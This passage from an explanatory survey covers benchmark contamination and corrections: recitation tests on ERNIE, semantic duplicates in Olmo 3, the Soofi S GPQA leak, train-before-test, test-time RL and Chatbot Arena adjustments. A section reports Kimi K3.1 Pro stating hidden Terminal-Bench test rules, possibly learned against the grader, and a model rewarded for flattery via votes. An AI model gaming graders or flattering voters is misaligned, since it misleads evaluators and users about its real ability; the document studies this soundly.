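The figure of 86.5% is more plausible, but there are two reasons to doubt it. First, ERNIE recites tests in order, which suggests that its training data contained the whole file. The unrecited fifth of GSM8K may be the problems it memorised less well, in which case its score on them is inflated too. Second, the recited problems may be easier, because short, simple problems are probably easier both to memorise and to solve. ERNIE might therefore have solved more than 86.5% of them without having seen them. An evaluator could check this by comparing the scores on the two groups of problems of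 DeepSeek's model, which recited almost none of GSM8K. But that comparison would not show how many of the unrecited problems were in ERNIE's training data.

The leak made a bigger difference on GPQA-Main, the 448-question set that contains GPQA-Diamond. ERNIE scored 59.2% overall, with about 76% on the questions it recited and 50% on the rest. Leaving out the recited questions puts it level with the other three models, which scored between 47.5% and 50.9%. Marking the recited questions wrong lowers its score to 32.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

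If we leave out the leaked questions on all 20 benchmarks, ERNIE averages about 84% and stays first. That average is not very reliable, because it includes a HumanEval score based on only the six problems that ERNIE did not recite. The seven benchmarks where every model recited under 1% of the questions allow a better comparison. ERNIE averages 83.9% on those, Hy3 82.0%, MiMo 80.1% and DeepSeek 77.6%. These scores suggest that ERNIE is about as good as the best of the other three and that it ranks last because of the zero-credit rule, although undetected leaks or targeted training could have raised them too.

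The matching rule also affects the Anti-Hack score. HumanEval+ uses the same 164 programming problems as HumanEval but tests the programs more thoroughly and has its own reference solutions. ERNIE's Anti-Hack score is 3.7% on HumanEval and 78.7% on HumanEval+. The model recited nearly all of the problems in both cases but rarely gave the HumanEval+ solution, so the strict rule counted few of the HumanEval+ problems as leaked. If reciting the problem is enough to count as a leak, the HumanEval+ score falls to 1.2%.

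The rule can also penalise a model for answers it did not memorise. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, consists of paired sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one sentence can often write the other. All four models "recited" 13% to 14% of it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* warns that these matches are not evidence of a leak, but still removes credit for them in its averages. This lowers each model's average by about half a point, which is over a third of the total that DeepSeek and Hy3 lose.

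### Hidden tests in Kimi K3.1

Recitation can also expose contamination in finished models. The Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes it as Kimi K3 with further training. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker tested both models on Terminal-Bench, which sets command-line tasks and grades them with tests that the model can't see. K3.1 Pro stated rules from those hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts, while K3 never did.

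*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison with one attempt per task. While solving the tasks normally, K3.1 Pro stated a hidden rule on 9 of 63, compared with 1 for K3. When the researchers wrote the start of each model's reasoning to make it list its instructions, the counts were 34 and 6 out of 66. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale without giving vocal ranges, yet K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks.

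A knowledgeable model could guess some of these rules, since vocal ranges for choral writing are fairly standard. An automatic judge did the counting in the replication and may have made mistakes. But guesses and a lenient judge should have affected K3 similarly, so most of the difference probably comes from the later training. The training data may have included the hidden tests, or the model may have learned the rules by trial and error against the benchmark's grader.

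Neither set of counts gives a corrected score, because a model that knows a rule might have passed the task without it. Sometimes knowing the rule does seem to matter. On a task about measuring radioactivity in food, K3.1 Pro considered an extra correction to its result, rejected it because of a nonexistent instruction, and submitted a value that the hidden test accepted.

### Duplicates in different words

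Removing credit question by question does not work when the training data contains the same problems in other words. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. They call the result soft contamination, and they looked for it in Olmo 3's published training data.

The researchers searched all of the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the earlier text, about 260 gigabytes in total. Software turned each passage and each test question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a language model then judged the closest matches. Every MBPP problem and 76% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate in this data. The search also found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed this error.

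To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories such as murder mysteries. Before this training the model scored 66%. Afterwards it scored 86% to 88% on both halves of the test, whether the duplicates were exact copies or rewritten stories. Training on similar text that did not duplicate any question made almost no difference.

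This is a serious problem for any correction that relies on the unleaked questions. An evaluator who knew exactly which half had leaked and left it out would still report a score of about 87%, 21 points higher than the model scored before.

Whether those 21 points are inflation depends on whether the model also improved at other tasks. Its score on TrueDetective, another set of mystery stories, stayed at about 28%, but this is weak evidence of inflation because guessing would score about 24%. The MBPP results look more like ordinary learning. Rewritten duplicates of half the problems raised scores by 9 points on that half and 7 on the other, and raised the HumanEval score from 55% to 67%. On ZebraLogic, rewritten duplicates made little difference or lowered the score.

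In these experiments the model trained on little except duplicates, so Spiesberger and colleagues ran a more realistic version. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with rewritten MuSR questions and trained three models for ten passes through the data. These models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the MuSR questions that had no duplicates than the same models trained only on ordinary examples. For Olmo 3, more than half of that gap arose because the model trained only on ordinary examples got worse during training.

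The dose may also be too high for most benchmarks. It is four duplicates of each question per 10,000 examples, the rate that Spiesberger and colleagues estimated for MBPP. But MBPP consists of common programming exercises, and they found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data. An accidental gain of 10 points is therefore more likely on a test of standard exercises than on one with unusual questions. On the other hand, developers now deliberately produce large amounts of reworded training data, and Olmo's data contains relatively little of it.

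### Reworded GPQA questions in Soofi S

In July 2026 a German research consortium found that it had contaminated its own model, Soofi S, in this way. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes the mistake. One of the model's training datasets was supposed to contain reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no practice questions, but Hugging Face, the website that hosts it, labels the whole test "train" by default. The team's software relied on the label and put reworded test questions into the training data, in English and in machine-translated German. People outside the project noticed the mistake when they inspected the published dataset.

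The developers had been tracking benchmark scores during training and saw nothing odd. The GPQA-Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, while scores rose by 9 points on a general science test and by 18 on HumanEval. The entire dataset of reworded questions made up about 0.05% of the training data for that stage.

A comparison with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture as Soofi S, gives a rough idea of the inflation. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), Soofi S originally beat Nemotron by 9.6 points on GPQA-Diamond. Its lead on the English average without GPQA is 0.6 points. Much of the 9.6-point lead is probably inflation, although the standard error of such a gap is close to 5 points with 198 questions.

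Droste and colleagues withdrew the GPQA scores instead of correcting them, and recalculated the averages of all 16 models without GPQA. This avoids having to estimate what Soofi S would have scored without the leak, but the comparison loses its test of graduate-level science. The averages also changed for reasons unrelated to the leak. The English average of Soofi S rose from 70.1 to 77.3, presumably because the withdrawn tests were harder than the rest, so the old and new averages are not comparable.

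The consortium now checks each dataset against a list of approved parts, which would have prevented the mistake. It also searches its training data for word sequences shared with the tests. That search would probably have missed most of these questions, since similar searches caught few reworded duplicates in the Olmo data.

### Are open developers punished for being open?

Outsiders could catch the Soofi S mistake only because the consortium had published its data. The Decoder reports that Nicolas Flores-Herr, one of the project's advisers, sees this as evidence that the open approach works. But openness also brought the project bad publicity that a closed developer with the same faulty software would have avoided. Spiesberger and colleagues have a similar worry about their findings on Olmo 3. They write that it would be unfair to assume that Olmo is unusually contaminated, and that doing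 so would create "a perverse incentive against transparency".

The complaint is partly right. Searching for reworded duplicates requires the training data, and the Anti-Hack score requires a base model that evaluators can run freely. Baidu and Xiaomi lost points because they had released such models. A company that offers only a finished assistant keeps its raw score, so it would be wrong to rank ERNIE, with a corrected score of 68.55, below a closed model with a raw score of 75. Evaluators can still test how a closed model behaves, although this reveals less than a search of the training data. Schaeffer and Räuker's report on K3.1 is dated 3 November 2026, a day before Moonshot had promised to release the model's weights, so such tests apparently don't require open weights.

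Openness can also help a developer. DeepSeek and Tencent each lost less than 1.5 points, and part of that loss came from the WinoGrande error, so the public now has some evidence that their scores don't depend on reciting the tests. Outsiders have no comparable way to check a closed developer's claim that the same is true of its model. The fairest policy is to compare adjusted scores only with other adjusted scores, and to treat the inflation in a closed model's score as unknown instead of zero.

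## Train-before-test, which gives every model the same preparation

Neither a rewritten test nor a search for leaked questions reliably detects targeted training. With train-before-test, the evaluator trains every model on the same practice material before giving them all the test, without trying to detect or remove earlier targeted training. If the extra training is thorough enough, a well-prepared model gains little from it and an unprepared one catches up, so any remaining gap has some other cause.

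Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) proposed the method for today's language models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the tests during training. This includes targeted training and choosing training data by its effect on benchmark scores (a form of overfitting by feedback). They consider such practices acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and compare them to altitude training. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, and the organisers responded by letting everyone train at altitude.

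Train-before-test partly revives a practice from the 2010s, when researchers routinely trained each language model on a benchmark's training set before testing it. After GPT-3, they mostly put a few solved examples in the prompt instead, which prepares a model much less.

### Two models that swap places

Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. Model A has learned the material for 60 of them. Its developer trained it on many multiple-choice questions, so it always picks the right letter for those 60. Model B has learned the material for 72 questions but has rarely seen this format. On half of those 72, it fails to match what it has learned to the right letter, and guesses. Guesses are right a quarter of the time.

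| | Score as released | Score after the same training |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 + 40/4 = 70 | 60 + 40/4 = 70 |
| Model B | 36 + 64/4 = 52 | 72 + 28/4 = 79 |

The evaluator now trains both models on a large set of other multiple-choice questions. Model A gains nothing because it had already learned the format, while B gains 27 points and overtakes it.

The new scores are suitable only for comparing the models. A still has its preparation and B now has just as much, so neither 70 nor 79 is an estimate of how an unprepared model would do.

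Train-before-test also doesn't correct for leaked questions, because practice on other questions doesn't make a model forget the answers it has memorised. If A had memorised the answers to 12 of the 40 questions it can't otherwise answer, it would score 72 + 28/4 = 79 both before and after the training, and would tie with B.

### Older and newer models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied the method to 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They tested the models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. They asked whether models trained after November 2023 were better than earlier ones trained with the same amount of computation. Around that time, developers began to report practices such as adding question-and-answer material to the main training data.

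The comparison uses a regression:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is a model's accuracy, and C is the computation used to train it, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Accuracy stays at r, the score from guessing, until log C reaches c, and then rises with log C at the rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and ε is noise. The important number is θ, the average lead in accuracy of newer models over older ones trained with equal computation.

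As released, newer models outscored older ones by 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained all 56 models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests and, separately, on about 600,000 mathematics problems. Older models gained far more from this training, and the gap afterwards was about half a point on each test, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Moving the cut-off date between older and newer models by two months in either direction gave similar results, as did a separate comparison of 36 chat models.

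Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also checked whether the method could remove an advantage they had created. They gave copies of the larger older models one round of practice, which put the copies 8.6 points ahead on MMLU and 22.3 ahead on GSM8K. After both groups received the full training, the difference was 0.6 points on each test. Few other corrections have passed a check like this, where the evaluator knows the source of the inflation.

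### Knowing the answer and choosing the letter

Leaked questions could also have given newer models their lead, so the researchers varied the format of the questions. In the usual MMLU format, the model receives four options and picks a letter. In the alternative, called cloze, it receives only the question, and the evaluator checks which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. The table gives the gap between newer and older models in percentage points. None of the gaps below 2 points is statistically significant.

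| Test | Cloze | Choosing a letter | Choosing a letter, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

A model that had memorised the questions and answers should have done better in both formats. The newer models did better only when they had to choose a letter, so they were probably better at multiple choice without knowing more. Their lead therefore counts as inflation if MMLU is supposed to measure knowledge.

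The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because its questions aren't multiple choice. Newer models may have led by 19 points because they had learned more school mathematics. Older models caught up after training on 600,000 practice problems. This shows that they could learn it too, but it doesn't make the newer models' skill less genuine. GSM1k showed that much of this skill carries over to new problems of the same kind. Train-before-test therefore removes the effect of some legitimate learning along with the inflation, and can't separate the two.

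The adjustment worked less well on some harder tests. It cut the newer models' lead from 1.4 points to 0.2 on GPQA, but only from 3.6 to 2.4 on MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while the practice questions mostly had four. When the researchers reduced MMLU-Pro to four options, the lead after training was 1.6 points and no longer statistically significant. They suspect that better-matched practice questions would shrink the gap further. That is plausible, but it makes any remaining gap hard to interpret, since the newer models could be better or the practice material could be unsuitable.

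Where the adjustment worked, models moved by an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking, and one moved by 16. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models had looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 and the older Pythia models, but after the training all three families improved with computation in much the same way. The apparent progress since November 2023, measured as the improvement in the best score at each level of computation, shrank to about a sixth of its original size. Newer models could still benefit users by being cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which took similar computation to train but is much more expensive to run because it has nearly nine times as many parameters.

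### Sudden jumps in ability

Researchers have long debated why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. On MMLU, small models score no better than guessing, and scores start to climb only at around 10²² training operations. Such jumps, called emergence, matter for forecasting because researchers can't predict them from tests on small models.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained the older models on increasing numbers of practice questions and measured how much computation a model needed before its MMLU score began to climb. That threshold fell from 1.3 × 10²² operations without practice to 5.6 × 10²⁰ after 64,000 questions, a drop of about 23 times. Scores also followed a straight line against the logarithm of computation much more closely, and the share of variance explained rose from 63% to 95%. GSM8K showed the same pattern, though less strongly. Part of the jump on MMLU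 therefore seems to come from the format. Small models had some of the knowledge but couldn't use it in a multiple-choice test until they had practised.

An earlier explanation for emergence was that marking answers only as right or wrong can hide gradual improvement. But the MMLU jump remained when the researchers used the Brier score, which gives partial credit for the probability a model assigns to the right answer. With practice, emergence still occurred but started in smaller models.

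### Do benchmarks agree on which model is best?

The first study compared groups of models on a few tests. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) examined whether equal preparation would make different benchmarks rank models in the same order. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, models' rankings changed less than their scores, but different language benchmarks often rank different models first.

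They took 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks that come with training sets, and trained each model separately for each benchmark, which produced 1,464 trained models. They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between benchmarks was 0.52 for the models as released and 0.76 after training. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks ranked about 24% of model pairs in opposite orders before training and about 12% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The average τ between the biggest outlier, a question-answering test called NQ-Open, and the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

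More agreement would be worthless if the training itself had created the order. To check this, the researchers measured how well each model, before any extra training, predicted ordinary text written in 2025, after all of the models had come out. For base models, this measure agreed well with the benchmark rankings after the extra training (τ = 0.78), so the order seems to reflect something the models already had. For models trained as assistants, the agreement was only 0.51, perhaps because that training makes them worse at predicting ordinary text.

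Much of the agreement comes from big models beating small ones. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, τ rose only from 0.19 to 0.28, so two benchmarks still ranked 36% of model pairs in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues expected this, because models of the same size differ less in the computation used to train them. But people usually choose among models of similar size and cost, and the rankings remain unreliable for that purpose.

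The choice of benchmarks also favoured the method slightly. The researchers left out five on which more than a fifth of the models, mostly very small ones, failed to improve with training.

### Reinforcement learning on the test questions

Train-before-test needs suitable practice material, which many reasoning benchmarks lack, and the choice of material can change the score substantially. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small mathematics model on 1,000 worked solutions from each of four public datasets in turn. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. A correction that varies this much could easily be larger than the inflation it is meant to remove.

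Their alternative, published in March 2026, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Every model goes through the same steps:

1. The evaluator picks one question with a known answer. The model answers it 32 times per round, and correct answers earn a reward. This teaches the model what kind of answer the test requires.
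2. The model then practises on the test questions themselves, without the official answers. It answers each one 32 times, and the most common answer serves as the correct one. If 18 of the 32 answers are "12", those 18 earn the reward.
3. The evaluator grades the trained model against the official answers.

The second step trains models on the test questions, which an evaluator would normally want to prevent, but it doesn't use the official answers, and a model can only reinforce answers it already tends to give. Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. Scores on the two halves were almost the same, so the models had not merely fitted the questions they practised on.

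The first step is essential on unfamiliar tasks. When Wang and Heckel skipped it on a test of medical diagnosis, one model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses. Because its answers nearly always matched each other, they nearly always earned the reward, but its accuracy was 25%.

With both steps, the results resemble those of the original method. The correlation between model rankings on GSM8K and another mathematics test, MathQA, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Changing the single labelled question moved a model's MATH500 score by less than a point. On the diagnosis test, Google's MedGemma-3-4B rose from 69.4% to 86%, and two small Qwen models scored about as well as human doctors.

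Variants of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that researchers had specially trained for mathematical reasoning beat the original by an average of 27 points, according to their developers. When the original and the variants were given the same preparation, that lead almost disappeared. One exception was a variant trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's much stronger R1 model, which stayed ahead. Wang and Heckel conclude that many published gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task.

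Part of the 27 points may have another cause, because the scores before preparation came from other papers and the scores after it came from Wang and Heckel's own harness. A Llama model scored 0.6% on MATH500 before preparation and 40.5% after. The 0.6% suggests that the model had not been giving its answers in a format the grader accepted. The model's specially trained variant fell from 50.0% to 46.3%, which may just reflect the change of harness.

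The preparation is also less equal than in the original method, because each model learns from its own majority answers, and a stronger model's answers are more often correct. Majority voting doesn't suit programming, where two correct programs seldom look alike. Wang and Heckel have not yet tried the method on tasks where a model uses tools over many steps.

### Potential and performance as shipped

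A more basic objection is that train-before-test measures potential, meaning how well a model does after further training for a task, while most buyers want to know how well it performs as shipped. If a company wants an assistant for its staff next week, it benefits from any work the developer has already done to teach the model such tasks, and a ranking that cancels out that work is misleading. In the example above, this company should choose model A. A law firm that plans to train a model on thousands of its own contracts should prefer B.

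The method's inventors largely accept this. An abstract on the Max Planck Institute's website recommends making train-before-test a default part of benchmarking, but the published paper presents it as a complement to ordinary testing. *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (Zhang, 2026) recommends ordinary leaderboards for people who will use a model unchanged and rankings of potential for those who will adapt one. The group runs LM-Harmony, a leaderboard that ranks models by potential.

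Access is a bigger practical obstacle. The evaluator needs the model's weights or a service that allows further training, and some commercial providers don't easily allow it. Zhang and colleagues reply that the providers are at fault, and that rankings of potential would give them a reason to allow this access. This may be right as a matter of policy, but it doesn't help an evaluator who has to compare closed models now. Zhang and colleagues also ask the makers of future benchmarks to supply training data, which many have stopped doing.

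The computing cost is considerable too. In the first study, training the models took about 10,000 hours on H100 chips, compared with 400 hours for testing them. Wang and Heckel timed the options for one very small model on GSM8K:

| Method | Cost relative to ordinary testing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary testing | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning on the test questions | 6.6 |
| Training on a shared practice set | 32 |

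Zhang and colleagues answer that evaluators could use fewer benchmarks, since after this training the ranking on one benchmark predicts the rankings on the others. That works for models of very different sizes, but it is less reliable for models of similar size, which are the hardest to choose between, because their rankings agree only weakly across benchmarks. Putting five solved examples in the prompt takes far less computation than full training and raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.61, over a third of the improvement that full training achieved.

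Finally, some models don't improve with more training. One that has already had plenty of practice should stay level, as model A did, but a very small model may be unable to learn the task, and a carefully tuned one may get worse. Several models in the first study, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, lost accuracy under the standard settings, and the researchers had to train them with smaller adjustments at each step. Zhang and colleagues let a model keep its original score if training doesn't help, but the model can still fall in the ranking if the evaluator's settings suit its rivals better. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested for this bias by giving only the newer models their best settings from a range of five. On MMLU, the newer models went from an estimated half a point behind the older ones to half a point ahead, so the choice of settings can't explain how a 7-point lead disappeared.

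## Chatbot Arena and its adjustments for style and selective submission

The corrections described so far apply to tests with fixed questions and known answers. Chatbot Arena, a public website that started in 2023, has no answer key to memorise, and visitors bring new questions every day. A visitor types any question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site names the models only after the vote.

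Votes can still overstate how good a model is. People may prefer an answer for its length or layout, and a developer may enter many versions of a model and publish only the best score. The site's operators (first called LMSYS, then LMArena, and now Arena) have tried to correct for both.

### From votes to ratings

Ranking models by their share of wins would flatter any model that mostly met weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor i a positive strength πᵢ:

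P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

If models A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, A beats B in 67% of votes, B beats C in 67%, and A beats C in 80%. The 80% figure follows even if A and C never meet, because both have met B. Arena estimates the strengths that make the actual votes most probable, then converts them to a scale like the one for chess ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of votes, and a lead of 10 points means winning 51.4%.

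Doubling every model's strength would not change any prediction, so only the differences between ratings are meaningful. An adjustment can therefore correct the ranking of models and the gaps between them, but Arena ratings have no absolute level to correct.

### Length and formatting as extra terms

In August 2024 the small model GPT-4o mini shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which surprised many users. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) traced part of the surprise to style. The method adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry model, which in logarithms becomes

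log [P(i beats j) / P(j beats i)] = βᵢ − βⱼ + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

where β is the logarithm of a model's strength. The z terms measure how the two answers differ in length, headings, bold text and lists, and the γ coefficients measure how much each difference sways voters. One regression estimates all of these together, and the β values become the adjusted ratings.

LMSYS divides each difference by the total for the two answers, (a − b)/(a + b), and then normalises the result so that the features are comparable. For answers of 520 and 500 tokens (short pieces of text), the relative difference is 0.02, while for answers of 40 and 20 tokens it is 0.33.

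Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival wins 56% of votes, an advantage of about 43 rating points. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists also tend to be long.

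The table shows how the overall ranks changed. Models can share a rank.

| Model | Unadjusted | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The top model stayed first, but four models that had tied for sixth ended up with ranks from 4th to 18th. On a subset of hard questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first and GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th.

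AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model picks the better of two answers, has a length-controlled version that works similarly. This version adjusts for length with the term tanh(d/σ), where d is the difference in length between the answers and σ is the spread of such differences. If σ were 200 tokens, 20 extra tokens would count as 0.10, 200 as 0.76 and 600 as 0.995. The correction almost stops growing once one answer is much longer than the other. It also treats 20 extra tokens the same way in a short answer as in a long one, which Arena's formula does not. Correcting for length doesn't make an AI judge reliable in other respects. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

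### When longer answers are better

Suppose model X typically writes answers one unit longer than model Y's and wins 56% of the votes between them. Voters may simply like long answers, or they may not care about length but find X's answers more useful because the extra text contains worked steps and warnings. Both explanations predict that longer answers win more often by the same margin, so the regression produces the same length coefficient and rates X and Y as equal. The 43 points it removes are inflation in the first case and real quality in the second. More votes would not distinguish the two cases.

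LMSYS acknowledges the problem and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. It planned randomised trials to measure the effect of style directly. A trial could show different voters the same answer with and without headings. Length is harder to test this way, because shortening an answer usually removes some of its content. Without such trials, the adjusted and unadjusted ratings are best read as two ends of a range. If voters prefer longer answers partly for their padding and partly for their substance, the fair rating lies between the two. A company that mainly wants a chatbot its customers will enjoy reading can use the unadjusted ratings.

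Some biases are easier to correct because they have nothing to do with quality. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into contests partway through. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. Arena added a term to correct for each bias. A model's position on the screen doesn't depend on its quality, so correcting for position removes only an unearned advantage.

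Developers can also win votes with features that the regression leaves out. By April 2025, newer models seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones, and Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emojis and five grades of sentiment to the controls in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. Models could next gain votes through flattery or a confident tone. This can happen without anyone planning it, because training on votes rewards whatever wins them. A control that suits one kind of question also may not suit another. In August 2025, Arena returned its web search leaderboard to the plain Bradley-Terry model after noticing that style affected votes differently there.

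### Twenty-seven variants from one company

Private testing distorts ratings through selective reporting. Arena let developers test any number of unreleased variants under code names and see the results, but it published scores only for models that later became public.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice using records of 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. To find the private variants, the researchers collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had developed them. They counted 27 variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard, another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for images, and none from academic laboratories. The counts are approximate because models sometimes name the wrong developer. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies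 they criticised and had its own models on the site.

Chatbot Arena's operator, LMArena, disputes that the practice was secret or reserved for favoured developers. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it points out that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and says that any developer could submit as many variants as the system could handle. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since January 2025. By late April 2025 LMArena counted more than 300 private tests, compared with some 400 models in total. But equal access wouldn't remove the distortion, because a company that could choose the best of 27 variants would still have an advantage over a university with only one.

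### How much the best of 27 gains by luck

If all 27 variants are equally good, the highest of their ratings lies on average 2.0 standard errors above the true value. For a model that wins about half its votes, the standard error is roughly 2/√n in units of β, or 347/√n rating points, where n is the number of votes. This ignores ties and treats the opponents' ratings as known. The expected luck of the winner is then:

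| Variants tested | In standard errors | Points after 1,000 votes each | Points after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

The last figure is close to the operators' own. LMArena simulated the effect and got about 11 points for 50 variants and 3,000 votes.

A 13-point difference in score corresponds to less than 2 percentage points in votes won, but it can change a model's rank when many models have similar scores. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from this noise.

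Selection also makes the published confidence intervals misleading. A 95% interval should miss the true value one time in twenty, but for the highest-rated of 27 equally good variants it misses about half the time, nearly always because the rating is too high. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" for each model, the best and worst rank it could have based on these intervals. This range will also be too favourable for a model picked from many variants.

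Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from simulations, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, the operators reply that the gain depends entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, an amount the researchers chose arbitrarily. They also object that the simulation mixes luck with the benefit of picking a better model.

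A correction should remove only the part of the winner's lead that comes from luck. Suppose the true scores of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant gets 3,000 votes. The winner will score about 42 points above the average variant, of which 38 are a real advantage and only 4 are luck. Subtracting the 13 points from the table would therefore remove 9 points of real advantage. Actual variants can differ this much. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, a difference of just over two standard errors.

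Even if Arena's voters really do prefer a variant, its score may still be inflated in a broader sense. A variant can win because it is more helpful or because its tone suits the people who visit the site, and choosing it for its tone is overfitting by feedback. But The Decoder quotes Arena's operators as calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences.

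### Correcting the score without the number of variants

A reader who sees a rating of 1,300 after 1,000 votes can't tell whether to subtract nothing or 25 points, because the deduction depends on how many variants the developer tested. To avoid deducting too much, the reader also needs the other variants' scores, which show how much the variants really differ. Arena has this information, but the public doesn't. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) offers a more elaborate guarantee, designed mainly to protect rankings against rigged votes, that can also account for selection among V private variants. The evidence required grows only logarithmically with V, so the guarantee is practical even when V is large, but someone still has to disclose V.

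If Arena keeps testing the chosen variant after its release and counts only the new votes, the boost from luck disappears, however many variants were tested. If it adds the new votes to the old ones, the boost shrinks more slowly. An initial boost of 13 points falls to about 6 after another 3,000 votes and to about 1 after another 27,000.

LMArena originally promised to mark a model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Since September 2025 Arena has applied a broader rule, labelling the score of any model it tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive. Fresh votes are a good way to correct scores inflated by luck, although launch announcements tend to appear while the score is still preliminary. They can't remove an advantage that comes from appealing to Arena's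 voters, because they come from the same kind of people.

### Who gets the votes and the questions

Private variants also give developers more data, because a developer that runs its own model for the site sees every question the model receives. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Arena also showed some companies' models far more often than others'. In early 2025, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, while no model from the startup Reka exceeded 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

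Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 models with public weights together received 29.7%, and another 41 fully open models received 8.9%. LMArena put the share for open models at 40.9% and complained that the study had undercounted them. The study's two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, so the dispute is mostly about which models to call open.

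The questions are valuable because many recur. Of the questions sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January. To see how much a developer could gain from them, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data. They compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, using GPT-4o as the judge.

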